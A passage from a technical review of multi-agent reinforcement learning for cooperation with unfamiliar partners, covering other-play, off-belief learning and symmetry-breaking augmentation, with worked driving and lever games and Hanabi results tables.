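To test whether these results carried over to people, Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the best agent trained with SAD, AUX and other-play, and one with a self-play agent that Hu and Foerster had released. The order was random, and the players were told nothing about the bots. Each deck was played by two people, one with each bot, so that a lucky deal could not favour either bot.

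People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot. The other-play bot did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on 2 and lost on 3. If the bots were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would come up about 4 times in 1,000.

These averages include points from games in which the players lost all three lives, but the ranking would be the same under strict scoring, which counts those games as zero. The players lost all three lives in 45% of games with the other-play bot. Even if each of those games had contributed 24 points, the most possible, the bot would still average 4.95 under strict scoring, above the self-play bot's maximum of 3.75.

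It is harder to say how much of the difference comes from other-play, because the self-play bot was a downloaded model trained with a different setup. The bot was also atypical of self-play agents. Hu and colleagues had chosen it for its cross-play performance, and it scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. A bot can therefore play well with agents from other runs of the same training method and still play badly with people.

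The higher score did not make the bot a better-liked partner. An earlier hand-written bot, designed to play with people, had averaged nearly as many points, about 15. According to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021), people still regarded rule-based bots as better teammates. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) includes the bot with other-play and the auxiliary task as a reference point because it plays well with other programs but gets poor ratings from people.

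### Ties that relabelling cannot break

Treutlein and colleagues found that several policies can share the highest other-play score and still fail to coordinate with one another, which is the weak point in the meta-equilibrium argument.

Their example has two levers and two rounds. It is the driving game with two meetings, except that a crash now costs 1 point. Other-play agents can do no better than toss a coin at the first meeting, and toss again at the second if they crashed. If they passed safely, they can be sure of passing again, but there are two ways to do it: both repeat their side, or both switch. Either way, the expected score is

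½ (1 + 1) + ½ (−1 + 0) = ½

because a fresh coin toss is worth 0 on average. If one driver repeats and the other switches, every success leads straight to a crash, and the score is

½ (1 − 1) + ½ (−1 + 0) = −½

The policies "repeat" and "switch" are both equivariant, because each stays the same when left and right are exchanged. No relabelling turns one into the other, so other-play does not expose its agents to the clash between them. Goyal and Janssen had raised the same difficulty for people in 1996. Among 320 agents that Treutlein and colleagues trained, 51% learned one policy and 49% the other. Agents from independent runs scored an average of −0.03 when paired.

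With ten levers instead of two, there is no tie. To switch after a success, the players would have to agree on one of the nine other levers, and they have no way to do that, so repeating is the only optimum. Whether other-play leaves a tie can therefore depend on details that have little to do with how hard the task seems.

The remedy is other-play with tie-breaking, in which each designer trains several policies and keeps the one ranked highest by a function that all designers share. Treutlein and colleagues used a neural network with fixed random weights, which assigns a number to each record of play. To keep private labels from affecting the result, they first renumbered the actions in each record by order of first appearance, starting from 0. Sharing a random seed for training would not work, because designers with different labels would still have different data. In the two-lever game,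 the cross-play score rose from −0.03 to 0.14 when each designer chose between two policies, to 0.48 with four and to 0.50 with eight. They also proved that the method is optimal when designers share an algorithm but no labels.

They then object to their own solution because a shared random ranking is an arbitrary convention that the designers agreed on in advance, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid. Of the 20 random rankings they tried, only 4 selected "repeat", which they consider the more reasonable policy.

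In a second example, ranking the tied policies cannot help, because none of them is sensible. The two players are no longer interchangeable, like a car and a lorry, because one has an extra task in a third round. After a crash, the best plan under other-play is for one particular vehicle to change sides while the other stays put, but the game provides no basis for choosing which. Agents from separate runs averaged 0.90 out of a possible 2 when paired. They would average 1.5 if both tossed a coin after a crash and repeated their choices after a success. Other-play never learns this policy, because each team scores higher on its own by assigning the roles.

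Interchangeable players raise a different problem. Treutlein and colleagues count swapping the players as a symmetry too, which Hu and colleagues had not done. Suppose two cars meet at a narrow bridge, and the pair earns 1 if one goes and the other waits, −½ if both wait and −1 if both go. If one driver is assigned to go and the other to wait, but random swaps may reverse each driver's role independently, each goes half the time and the pair averages 1/8. If each driver instead waits with probability 4/7, the average rises to 1/7. Because the best policy has to randomise, algorithms like SAD, which learn a value for each move and choose the move with the highest value, are not an obvious fit for this version of other-play.

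Such ties may also matter outside small games. In Hanabi, SAD with other-play scored over 8 points less in cross-play than in self-play, and Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the cause may be incompatible optima rather than incomplete training. They don't demonstrate this, but the "any colour means your fifth card" agent is what one would expect if they are right.

*Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer case, using other-play in simulated social networks of up to 1,000 agents. The agents guess whether a hidden value is 0 or 1, and some get a noisy private clue. Other-play stops them from all saying "1" from the start just to agree. But agents rewarded only for agreement could still coordinate by all guessing what their clues suggested or all guessing the opposite, because both rules stay the same when 0 and 1 are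 swapped. The researchers removed this convention by withholding the clues when only agreement was rewarded.

Treutlein and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which designers may share the general idea of an algorithm but no code, parameters or random seeds. They concede that the line between an idea and a detail is vague. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) evaluates how well zero-shot methods perform when implementation details differ.

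### Off-belief learning

Training can also deal with conventions that relabelling misses by stopping agents from reading anything into each other's moves. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes grounded information, which a move reveals by the rules of the game, from what the move reveals only to someone who knows the player's habits. If a partner points out a green card, the card is green whoever the partner is, but a player can infer that it is also playable only by knowing that the partner gives colour hints just for playable cards.

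Off-belief learning starts from a fixed policy π₀, usually one that picks every move at random. The learner looks for a policy π₁ that is best on the assumption that all past moves came from π₀ and all future moves will come from π₁. The value of being at history τ is then

V(τ) = E[ value of playing π₁ from here on ], with the hidden state drawn from what τ would imply if everyone had played π₀ so far

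A random player chooses its moves without regard to the cards, so its partner can't infer what the player knows from its choice of move. The partner still learns from a hint's literal content, because a hint that a card is green is true even when chosen at random.

In self-play, what a move means depends on the policy, and the best policy depends on what moves mean. This circularity allows several different codes to be self-consistent. Off-belief learning removes it by using a fixed policy, π₀, to determine what moves mean. At the last turn, π₀ determines what the player should believe about the hidden state, and therefore how good each move is. The turn before can then be worked out, and so on back to the start. Hu and colleagues prove that each π₀ leads to exactly one learned policy, π₁, provided that π₁ gives better moves higher probability by a fixed smooth formula. This formula gives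 exactly tied moves equal probability.

They demonstrate this with a version of the cat-and-dog game in which Alice's free signal is a light she can turn on or off. Removing a barrier so that Bob sees the pet subtracts 5 points instead of 3, and Bob gets only half a point for declining to guess. Guesses still score 10 or −10, and Alice can still end the game for 1 point.

Suppose Bob sees the light on. If he treats Alice's move as random, cat and dog are still equally likely, so a guess is worth 0 on average and he takes the half point. Alice can work out that turning on the light will earn them only ½. Ending the game earns 1, and removing the barrier earns 10 − 5 = 5, because Bob will then see the pet and guess right, so she removes the barrier. She expects Bob to infer nothing from her move but to act sensibly on what he sees.

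That second expectation distinguishes off-belief learning from cognitive hierarchies, an older approach in which each level of player responds to the levels below. The first level assumes a partner who acts at random in the future as well as the past. At that level, Alice expects her partner to guess at random even if she gives up 5 points to show the pet, so she ends the game for 1 point instead. In ten runs per method, self-play agents invented a code using the light and scored 10 or −10 with each other, depending on whether their codes matched. First-level hierarchy agents took the 1 point, and off-belief agents scored 5 with any partner trained by the same method.

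Other-play would also reach 5 here if its input specified that cats and dogs are interchangeable. Off-belief learning needs no list of symmetries, and it also removes codes that are not related by any symmetry, such as "any colour hint means play your oldest card" and "any colour hint means play your newest".

Off-belief learning has its own weakness, though, in games where players move at the same time. When two drivers meet once on the road, there are no past moves to reinterpret, so off-belief learning is the same as self-play and can settle on either side. Hu and colleagues suggest having the players choose one after the other, with the earlier choice hidden. With this change, in the game where both drivers can wait for 0.9, the later driver assumes that the earlier one picked left, right or waiting at random. Either side is then worth ⅓ and waiting only 0.3, so the later driver picks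 a side by coin toss. The earlier driver does best to pick a side too, and they average ½. Other-play's optimum earns 0.9, but waiting works only if both drivers expect it, and a random π₀ doesn't create that expectation.

Hanabi avoids this difficulty because players take turns. Hu and colleagues trained one network to estimate a player's hidden hand from games in which everyone moved at random. A second network, the level 1 agent, learned to play by trying out its moves on hands drawn from those estimates. For level 2, they repeated the procedure with level 1 in place of the random player, so that agents could infer what a sensible partner's move implies. They continued in the same way up to level 4. They also trained other-play agents with the auxiliary task on the same type of network, with five runs per method.

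| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

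At level 1, a team scores nearly 21 points with essentially no conventions. In more than 60% of its plays, the player knew both the colour and the rank of the card. Scores rise with each further level, and the gap between self-play and cross-play stays small because separate runs build on nearly the same level below. The added points come from conventions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) cites a measure of reliance on convention that rises from 1.57 percentage points at level 1 to 21.68 at level 5.

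The last three columns test the agents with partners from outside their own method, except that Rank Bot is one of the five other-play agents, which explains other-play's high score with it. Color Bot got extra reward for colour hints early in its training, and Clone Bot imitates records of human games. Other-play's score of 4.05 with Color Bot casts doubt on its cross-play score. Ranks are not interchangeable, so other-play does not remove codes based on them, and its agents consistently learn to use rank hints to mean "play this". Some of their success with one another therefore comes from a habit they happen to share, which fails with a partner that prefers colours.

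Off-belief agents do much better with Clone Bot, the closest thing in the table to a person. Even so, level 4 agents score 7 points less with it than with separately trained agents of their own kind. Clone Bot learned its conventions from people, and no agent in the table had trained with a partner like that.

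## 2024: flipping the conventions of training partners

Agents trained by other-play or off-belief learning do well with one another largely by avoiding arbitrary conventions. This is little help to a newcomer whose partners already have conventions and won't change them, because it needs to recognise and follow them.

Hammond and colleagues train for this ability with symmetry-breaking augmentation (SBA), which they first published in February 2024 and revised in April 2025. The newcomer practises with partners who have their own conventions, and a random symmetry changes those conventions each episode. Their opening example is a traffic conductor who must learn which colours make drivers stop. If every driver in training stops at red and goes on green, the conductor learns only that code. Relabelling the colours lets the conductor practise with drivers who stop at blue or go on yellow,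 without anyone having to train such drivers.

### Learning from a fixed set of partners

The usual starting point is a best response to a training population. Call the newcomer's policy π_A and the joint policy of a team in the population π_j. Hammond and colleagues score the newcomer by letting it take each of the n seats in turn, while members of the same team fill the others:

J_AHT(π_A, π_j) = (1/n) · Σ over seats i of J(π_A in seat i, π_j in the other seats)

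The best response maximises the average of this score over the population. The partners' policies are frozen, and only the newcomer learns.

*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) describes training with a varied population of partners as a dominant approach to ad hoc teamwork, but one with limited ability to adapt beyond those partners. A best response to the training population relies on the conventions that were common in it, which may be rare elsewhere, and gets no practice with any others. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) point out in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* that training on an even mix of partners optimises performance for that mix only.

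A larger population would help, but the number of possible conventions grows quickly. Hanabi's colours can be relabelled in 120 ways, so six policies can stand for up to 720 different partners. Training all of these partners separately would take a great deal of compute, whereas relabelling the six policies takes almost none.

### How the flip works

SBA keeps the population and changes the objective:

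π* = argmax over π_A of E[ J_AHT(φ(π_A), π_j) ], with π_j drawn uniformly from the population and φ uniformly from Φ

The formula relabels the newcomer and leaves the partners alone. In practice, each training episode goes as follows:

1. Draw a partner team and a symmetry φ at random, and keep both for the whole episode.
2. Translate everything the newcomer observes with φ⁻¹, the inverse relabelling.
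3. Let the newcomer choose an action in its own labels, given its translated history.
4. Translate that action with φ and carry it out in the game.
5. Let the partners observe the untranslated game and follow their usual policies.
6. Update the newcomer from the episode as it appeared in the newcomer's own labels.

Suppose the partner always keeps right and the draw is the left-right flip. At the first meeting, the newcomer's input is "the other car kept left". If the newcomer then chooses left at the second meeting, the program changes this to right and the cars pass safely. In the newcomer's record, the other car kept left, the newcomer kept left too and it earned a point, so it has had the same practice as it would with a partner that keeps left.

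Steps 2 to 4 carry out the relabelled policy φ(π_A), which *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) writes in a form close to these steps:

φ(π)(a | τ) = π(φ⁻¹(a) | φ⁻¹(τ))

Hammond and colleagues' algorithm instead translates observations with φ and actions with φ⁻¹. On average this makes no difference, because a uniform draw is as likely to produce a symmetry as its inverse. But the two translations must be inverses of each other. For example, if φ sends red to green, green to blue and blue to red, a learner that names the colour it sees will see a red light as green and answer "green". The inverse turns this back into "red". Using φ for both translations would turn the answer into "blue".

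Step 6 is also easy to get wrong. Hammond and colleagues write that the newcomer learns from relabelled observations and actions, but their pseudocode stores the original ones. A newcomer trained on the originals would learn only about its partners' existing conventions, and the relabelling would serve no purpose.

Nothing in the procedure depends on a particular learning algorithm. It does need a list of the task's symmetries in advance, as other-play does.

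### Why relabelling one agent is enough

Relabelling a whole team leaves its score unchanged. Applying φ⁻¹ to both sides of a pair therefore gives

J(φ(π_A), π_j) = J(φ⁻¹(φ(π_A)), φ⁻¹(π_j)) = J(π_A, φ⁻¹(π_j))

Relabelling the newcomer by φ gives exactly the same score as relabelling its partner by φ⁻¹ instead. Since φ⁻¹ is also a uniform draw from Φ, SBA trains a best response to every relabelled version of every partner in the population.

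Relabelling the newcomer is more practical than relabelling the partners, because the program translates for only one agent, however large the team. It also doesn't have to change the partners' observations or actions, which would be impossible if a partner were a physical robot outside the trainer's control.

With two teammates, the same step gives

J(φ(π_A), π_j², π_j³) = J(π_A, φ⁻¹(π_j²), φ⁻¹(π_j³))

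so both teammates end up with the same relabelling. This is essential. It might seem that a separate relabelling for each teammate would produce more variety, but it would break the conventions that the teammates share with each other. Suppose three cars meet in pairs, and each pair earns 1 point if its drivers keep to matching sides. If both teammates keep right, or both keep left, a newcomer who joins in brings the total to 3. If one keeps right and the other left, they clash with each other and the newcomer can match only one of them, so the total is at most 1. Practice with such a team would teach the newcomer about partners who cannot work together in the first place.

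### Five levers in training, ten in the test

Hammond and colleagues first tried SBA on the game with ten levers paying 1 point each, played over two rounds. In the second round, each player knows which lever the other pulled in the first. The training population has five partners, each with a different lever that they always pull. The test population has ten partners, one for each lever.

A newcomer can't know the partner's lever in the first round, but in the second round it can copy what it saw. The average scores over 30 training runs follow from this:

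| Method | Training partners | Test partners |
|---|---|---|
| Plain best response | 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 | 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 |
| SBA | 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 | 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 |

In training, the plain best response first pulls one of the five levers in use, which is right one time in five, and then always pulls the correct lever. In the test, its first guess is right one time in ten. It then copies the five partners whose levers it knows from training, but scores nothing in the second round with the other five. It learned five separate responses instead of the general rule "pull what your partner pulled". Even pulling at random whenever it saw an unfamiliar lever would have raised its average to 0.65.

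The SBA newcomer meets partners on all ten levers during training, so it learns all ten responses. It gives up 0.1 points because it can no longer use the fact that the original population pulled only five levers. If a share m of the test partners pull one of those five levers, the plain best response earns 0.2m in the first round and m in the second, or 1.2m in total. This exceeds the SBA newcomer's 1.1 only if m is above 11/12, or about 92%.

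SBA would need only one training partner here, because relabelling one lever can produce any of the others. A plain best response to that partner could pull the same lever twice, earning 2 in training and 0.2 in the test.

These results show that the method works as intended, but the game suits it perfectly because every test partner is a relabelled copy of every training partner and one simple rule works with all of them. Hammond and colleagues present the game as a proof of concept, and Hanabi is the harder test.

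### The same operation in other-play

SBA uses the same relabelling as other-play but a different kind of partner. In other-play, the newcomer's partner follows the newcomer's own policy under another relabelling, and both sides change during training. In SBA, the partner is frozen and keeps its convention for the whole episode, whatever the newcomer does.

In the two-meeting driving game, copying the side the other driver chose at the first meeting works well with a fixed driver. It works badly between two copiers, because if they clash at the first meeting, both switch sides and clash again. If other-play also treats the two drivers as interchangeable, as in Treutlein and colleagues' version, one of its best policies is to keep the same side after a match and toss a coin again after a clash.

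| Policy | With a driver who never changes sides | With another driver using the same policy |
|---|---|---|
| Toss, then copy (SBA) | 1.5 | 1 |
| Toss, then repeat after a match or toss again after a clash (other-play) | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Each policy is better with the kind of partner it was trained for. With a fixed partner, the other-play driver could be certain of the correct side after a clash, but it tosses a coin anyway. Other-play's second solution, switching sides after every match, would do even worse with a fixed driver, averaging 0.75.

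This is also why SBA needs partners that break symmetries, while other-play is designed to remove such behaviour. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) describes ad hoc teamwork as largely the problem of quickly inferring an unfamiliar teammate's characteristics. Under SBA, the newcomer faces this kind of problem in every episode, because it has to work out which version of a partner it is playing with. If the partners are already equivariant, all their versions are the same and flipping them adds nothing.

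### Flipping to save data

Researchers also use symmetry in training so that agents can learn the same task from less experience. In *ESP* (2023), Yu, Shi and colleagues consider a task in which several agents have to cover several targets without colliding. If the whole scene turns by 90 degrees, the best joint plan turns with it and has the same value. Their program therefore stores each record of play along with a copy in which the positions and movements of all the agents are rotated. *Reflex* (2026) does something similar with left-right reflection for single agents that control physical movement. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses symmetry to reduce the data needed to infer the rewards behind a team's behaviour.

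Flipping a record of two learners driving past each other on the right gives a valid record of them passing on the left, without another trip. But the flip changes both drivers' sides together, so the new record contains no clash and gives neither driver any practice with a partner who won't adapt.

The effect of flipping a record depends on who drove the other car. If it was a frozen right-hand driver, flipping the whole record would show the newcomer a trip with a frozen left-hand driver, the same experience that SBA provides. If the partner was also learning, the flipped record is only another view of the same team.

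Yu and colleagues also point out that rotated records can make training unstable. The algorithm they use as an example compares how likely the recorded action is under the new policy with how likely it was under the policy that produced the record. A rotated action may be one that the old policy would hardly ever have chosen in the rotated scene, which can badly distort the comparison. To prevent this, they add a penalty that pushes the policy to behave in rotated scenes as it does in the originals. SBA avoids the problem because the newcomer chose each action, in its own labels, during the episode.

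The penalty would be harmful in the driving game, because a symmetry that saves data in one task can prevent agents from settling on a useful convention in another. Rotating a scene with targets usually produces a different scene, so a policy can still make a definite choice, such as going to the nearest target. Before two drivers first meet, however, the flipped scene looks the same as the original. A policy that treats the two consistently must choose left and right with equal probability, so two drivers following it clash half the time.

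### What the best newcomer looks like

An equivariant newcomer doesn't need flipped partners in the first place. If φ(π_A) = π_A, then

J(π_A, φ(π_j)) = J(φ(π_A), φ(π_j)) = J(π_A, π_j)

so it does equally well with a partner and with every relabelled version of that partner. A driver who tosses a coin and then copies averages 1.5 with right-hand drivers, and must therefore average 1.5 with left-hand drivers.

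Some equivariant policy is always among the best for SBA. The proof uses the linearity of expected return in a mixed policy. If a newcomer tosses a coin before an episode to choose between two policies, its expected score is the average of the two policies' scores. Villin and colleagues use the same property for both mixtures of the learner's policies and mixtures of partners.

Take any policy π, and let π_Φ again be the policy that plays a randomly drawn version of π throughout each episode. By linearity,

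J(π_Φ, π_j) = E[ J(φ(π), π_j) ], with φ drawn uniformly from Φ

The right-hand side is what π scores under SBA with this partner. The left-hand side is what π_Φ scores with the same partner and no flipping. And π_Φ is equivariant, because relabelling it only changes the order of equally likely draws. (It needs no extra memory for the draw: since an agent's history includes its own actions, an ordinary policy can reproduce the same behaviour.)

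Every SBA score is therefore the ordinary score of some equivariant policy, and an equivariant policy's ordinary and SBA scores are the same. So the highest possible SBA score equals the highest score any equivariant policy can achieve with the original, unflipped partners.

SBA may still produce a newcomer that isn't equivariant. In the driving game, a copier that always opens on the right earns 2 with right-hand drivers and 1 with left-hand drivers, an average of 1.5. A copier that tosses a coin for its opening move earns 1.5 with both. SBA doesn't favor either copier because their averages are equal, but someone who cares about the worst case would prefer the one that tosses a coin. Using a network that can represent only equivariant policies is one way to ensure that the newcomer is equivariant, and it also removes the need to flip the partners.

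### When an even draw is a mistake

SBA makes every relabelling equally likely, but in practice some conventions may be more common than others. An invented example shows when this matters. Suppose a share p of drivers always keeps right, the rest always keep left, and a newcomer meets the same driver T times. A newcomer trained only among right-hand drivers may always keep right, which earns pT on average. A newcomer that tosses a coin at the first meeting and then copies the other driver earns ½ + (T − 1) = T − ½ on average.

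The flipped training pays off only if T − ½ is greater than pT, or

p < 1 − 1/(2T)

| Meetings with the same driver | Flipping pays if the share keeping right is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 5 | 90% |
| 10 | 95% |
| 50 | 99% |

A single meeting leaves no time to adapt, so someone who knows that most drivers keep right should keep right. With about two-thirds of the world keeping right, adapting is better when a pair meets at least twice. Subtracting points from the pair for a crash wouldn't change these thresholds, because it would rescale and shift all the scores in the same way.

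A third option is a newcomer that opens on the right and then copies. It earns p + (T − 1), which beats the coin-tosser whenever right-hand drivers are in the majority. If p is 95% and there are ten meetings, the fixed driver and the coin-tosser both average 9.5 points, while this newcomer averages 9.95. Training could produce such a newcomer by flipping the partner in about one episode out of ten. It would learn to copy from the rare flips and to open on the right from the unflipped majority. In this example, the benefit comes from including some flipped partners, and making them as common as the originals lowers the average score by up to half a point.

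The case for an even draw is strongest when nobody knows what partners to expect. Villin and colleagues train agents against the worst possible mix of partners rather than a fixed one, adjusting the mix as the learner improves. In tests that included cooperative cooking tasks, their agents were more robust than agents trained by self-play or as best responses to an even mix. In the driving example, a newcomer who knew the mix could earn T − 1 plus the share of the more common side. This is lowest when the sides are equally common, so the even draw is already the worst case. The copier that tosses a coin for its first move earns T − ½ on average with either type of driver, whereas the copier that starts on the right is guaranteed only T − 1.

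The same is true of the relabelled versions of any single partner. If one version is more common than the others, a newcomer can only gain from knowing this, so no mix is harder than an even one. The argument doesn't extend to the choice among different partners in the population. SBA draws these evenly too, but some may be much harder to play with than others, so Villin and colleagues' method is more useful for this choice.

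An even draw is more realistic for some populations of partners than for others. Separate self-play runs may settle on any version of a policy unless, as Muglich and colleagues note, something such as the initial settings or extra rewards favours one. An even draw is therefore a reasonable model of colour codes in Hanabi populations trained without such a bias, but a poor model of traffic lights, since drivers almost everywhere stop at red.

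The way researchers test SBA can hide this problem. Hammond and colleagues' evaluation formula randomly relabels the test partners as well, which enlarges the test population and makes the averages less noisy. It also makes all versions of each partner equally common in the test, however often a newcomer would actually meet each version.

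## Tests of flipped partners in Hanabi

Hanabi is a harder test of SBA than the lever game because separately trained teams can also disagree about what rank hints mean or which card to discard first, and swapping colours doesn't change those habits. Hammond and colleagues asked whether practice with recoloured versions of a few partners would help an agent play with partners who also differ in other ways.

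### Partners and training sets

The partners were two-player Hanabi agents that other researchers had trained and released: 13 SAD agents, 12 independent Q-learning agents, 12 other-play agents and 5 off-belief agents. Most of the newcomers practised with the first two kinds. These depend much more on arbitrary colour codes than the other two, according to Augmentation Impact, the paper's measure of how much relabelling changes a population's scores.

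Independent Q-learning (IQL) is a simpler method than SAD. Each agent estimates Q(τ, a), the total reward it can expect if it takes action a after history τ and chooses its best moves from then on. After each move, it shifts this estimate towards

r + γ · max over a′ of Q(τ′, a′)

where r is the reward it has just received, τ′ is the history after the move and a′ is any move it could make next. It then plays the move with the highest estimate, apart from some random moves during training. "Independent" means that each agent treats its teammates as part of the environment. This is inaccurate while the teammates are also learning, because the environment then keeps changing. IQL agents also lack SAD's extra input, and Hammond and colleagues describe their conventions as much weaker than SAD's.

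The newcomers also learn by IQL, which treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment. This assumption is correct for them because their partners are frozen. Their network keeps memory between turns, so a newcomer can in principle work out a partner's code during a game and adjust to it.

For each kind of partner, Hammond and colleagues made training sets of one policy, six policies, or all but two, and used the remaining policies as test partners. With one training policy, they ran every possible split, 13 for SAD and 12 for IQL. For the larger sets, they drew ten splits at random. In each split, they trained one newcomer with SBA and another as a plain best response to the same partners, without relabelling.

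With six partners, a plain newcomer meets each one in one game out of six. Hanabi's colours can be rearranged in 120 ways, so an SBA newcomer meets any particular partner in its original colours in only one game out of 720. Memorising the original codes therefore helps it little.

### Scores with held-out partners

These are the average scores from the paper's 2024 text, with standard errors across the splits. A team that loses all three lives scores 0.

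| Training partners | Plain best response | SBA | Gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 SAD | 8.15 ± 1.28 | 9.12 ± 1.42 | 0.97 | 0.021 |
| 6 SAD | 13.09 ± 0.49 | 15.40 ± 0.49 | 2.31 | 0.002 |
| 11 SAD | 14.69 ± 1.05 | 16.34 ± 1.29 | 1.65 | 0.002 |
| 1 IQL | 11.52 ± 1.08 | 11.84 ± 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.187 |
| 6 IQL | 15.04 ± 0.37 | 16.08 ± 0.42 | 1.04 | 0.004 |
| 10 IQL | 15.34 ± 0.80 | 15.95 ± 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.004 |

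SBA has the higher average in every row. Its gains are larger with SAD partners, as expected if SAD agents depend more on colour codes.

Practising with several partners accounts for most of the new agents' ability to play with unfamiliar agents, whether or not the partners' colours are flipped. In Hu and colleagues' tests, SAD agents from separate runs averaged only 2.52 points with each other. A best response to six SAD agents, trained without flipping, scored 13.09 with agents it had never met, and flipping added another 2.31. Even with flipping, the score is far below the roughly 24 points that SAD agents score with their own training partners.

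With only two test partners per split, a newcomer's score depends heavily on which two it gets. Both newcomers in a split face the same two, so the useful comparison is between their scores within each split. This makes it less important that some of the standard errors are larger than the gains.

The p-values come from a paired permutation test on the difference between the two newcomers in each split. The test calculates how often differences of those sizes would average at least as far from zero if their signs were random. Ten splits allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of signs. The most extreme are all plus and all minus, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. If the test treats each split as one pair, the results for six and eleven SAD partners mean that the SBA newcomer did better in all ten splits. The IQL p-value of 0.004 is the next possible value, 4/1,024, which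 is consistent with nine splits in favour of SBA and one slightly against.

However, ten splits are weaker evidence than ten separate experiments because their training sets overlap. Any two sets of eleven SAD partners share at least nine.

### Fewer lost games

The appendix also gives the share of games in which the team lost its third life. With six SAD training partners, this fell from 39% to 28%. Since lost games score 0, dividing the overall average by the share of games that were not lost gives the average score in those games:

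plain best response: 13.09 / 0.61 ≈ 21.5

SBA: 15.40 / 0.72 ≈ 21.4

The two newcomers score about the same in games the team survives, so nearly all of the gain comes from losing fewer games. The same is true with six IQL partners, where the share of lost games fell from 27% without flipping to 21% with it, and the average score in the remaining games was 20.6 without flipping and 20.4 with it.

The size of the gain therefore depends on the scoring rule. If teams kept their points after losing the third life, and both newcomers averaged x points in those games, the gain with six SAD partners would be 2.31 − 0.11x, or about 1.5 points if x were 7.

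We would expect a newcomer that misunderstands its partners less to lose fewer games. If a newcomer hints red to mean "discard this" and the partner reads it as "play this", the team can lose a life.

### The comparison with Generalised Beliefs

Hammond and colleagues also compare their result with the best earlier score for SAD partners. Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI*, proposed learning conventions through a model of what players should believe. Muglich and colleagues have a pool of policies play in self-play and train a network on those games to predict what a player can't see, which in Hanabi is the player's own hand. The network predicts the hidden features one at a time, taking into account those it has already predicted. For a hand of two cards, c₁ and c₂, this means

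P(c₁, c₂ | τ) = P(c₁ | τ) · P(c₂ | c₁, τ)

The model is meant to produce beliefs that remain useful when a partner follows a policy outside the pool. A player can feed the model's internal summary of the game into its own policy, or use the predicted hands to try out moves before choosing one.

With six SAD training partners, this method scored 12.47 ± 1.02 according to Hammond and colleagues' main results, or 12.36 ± 0.96 according to their appendix. They report that SBA scored 15.40, which is 2.93 points above the first figure. But the plain best response, with neither flipping nor a belief model, also beat that figure by 0.62 points. They attribute this in a footnote to newer and better-tuned code from the off-belief learning project. Flipping can therefore account for at most 2.31 of the 2.93 points.

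Neither comparison shows that belief models are a poor choice, because nobody ran Generalised Beliefs on the newer code and the two approaches could be combined. Hammond and colleagues suggest shuffling the colours when a player tries out moves in advance, so that it doesn't rely on one guess about its partner's code.

### Partners of another kind

The held-out partners so far had the same training method as the practice partners. Hammond and colleagues also tested the newcomers with agents from the other three populations. These are the scores after practice with six partners:

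| Practised with | Tested with | Plain best response | SBA | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | IQL | 15.22 ± 0.25 | 16.71 ± 0.22 | 0.002 |
| SAD | Other-play | 15.69 ± 0.26 | 17.72 ± 0.26 | 0.002 |
| SAD | Off-belief | 4.51 ± 0.21 | 3.85 ± 0.16 | below 0.01 |
| IQL | SAD | 13.23 ± 0.15 | 13.70 ± 0.19 | 0.156 |
| IQL | Other-play | 15.71 ± 0.24 | 16.42 ± 0.16 | 0.021 |
| IQL | Off-belief | 5.73 ± 0.24 | 5.50 ± 0.20 | 0.330 |

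After practice with SAD partners, flipping raised scores with IQL partners by about 1.5 points and with other-play partners by about 2. These newcomers scored 16.71 with IQL partners, slightly more than the 16.08 of newcomers that had practised with other IQL agents. But SBA newcomers that had practised with IQL partners scored 13.70 with SAD partners, well below the 15.40 of those that had practised with SAD. Hammond and colleagues think that adapting to IQL's weaker conventions does not prepare newcomers enough for SAD's stronger ones.

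Other-play agents, which already avoid colour codes, also served as practice partners. As expected, shuffling their colours made little difference. With held-out other-play partners, the plain newcomer scored 19.27 ± 0.42 and the SBA newcomer 19.39 ± 0.42 (p = 0.164). Shuffling made no significant difference with SAD, IQL or off-belief partners either. If it helped in the other tests simply by making training more varied, one would expect some benefit here too.

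Both newcomers do badly with off-belief partners. Off-belief agents score over 20 points with one another. When trained with six SAD agents, the plain best response averages only 4.51 points with off-belief partners, and the SBA newcomer averages 3.85. Flipping lowered the average at every training set size for both SAD and IQL, although only the drop from 4.51 to 3.85 was clearly significant.

### Hinting fewer colours

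Hammond and colleagues attribute both the gains and the loss to the hints that newcomers give. After practice with SAD or IQL partners, SBA newcomers hint colours significantly less often than plain best responses do, and rely on other hints, such as ranks. After practice with other-play partners, the two kinds of newcomer hint colours about equally often.

A hypothetical partner shows why flipping has this effect. Suppose it plays its newest card after a red hint and discards its oldest card after a hint of any other colour. Once the colours are shuffled, the newcomer can't tell at the start of a game which colour means "play". If it hints a random colour, the partner plays a card one time in five and discards one otherwise. A rank hint has the same effect in every version of this partner, so it is safer.

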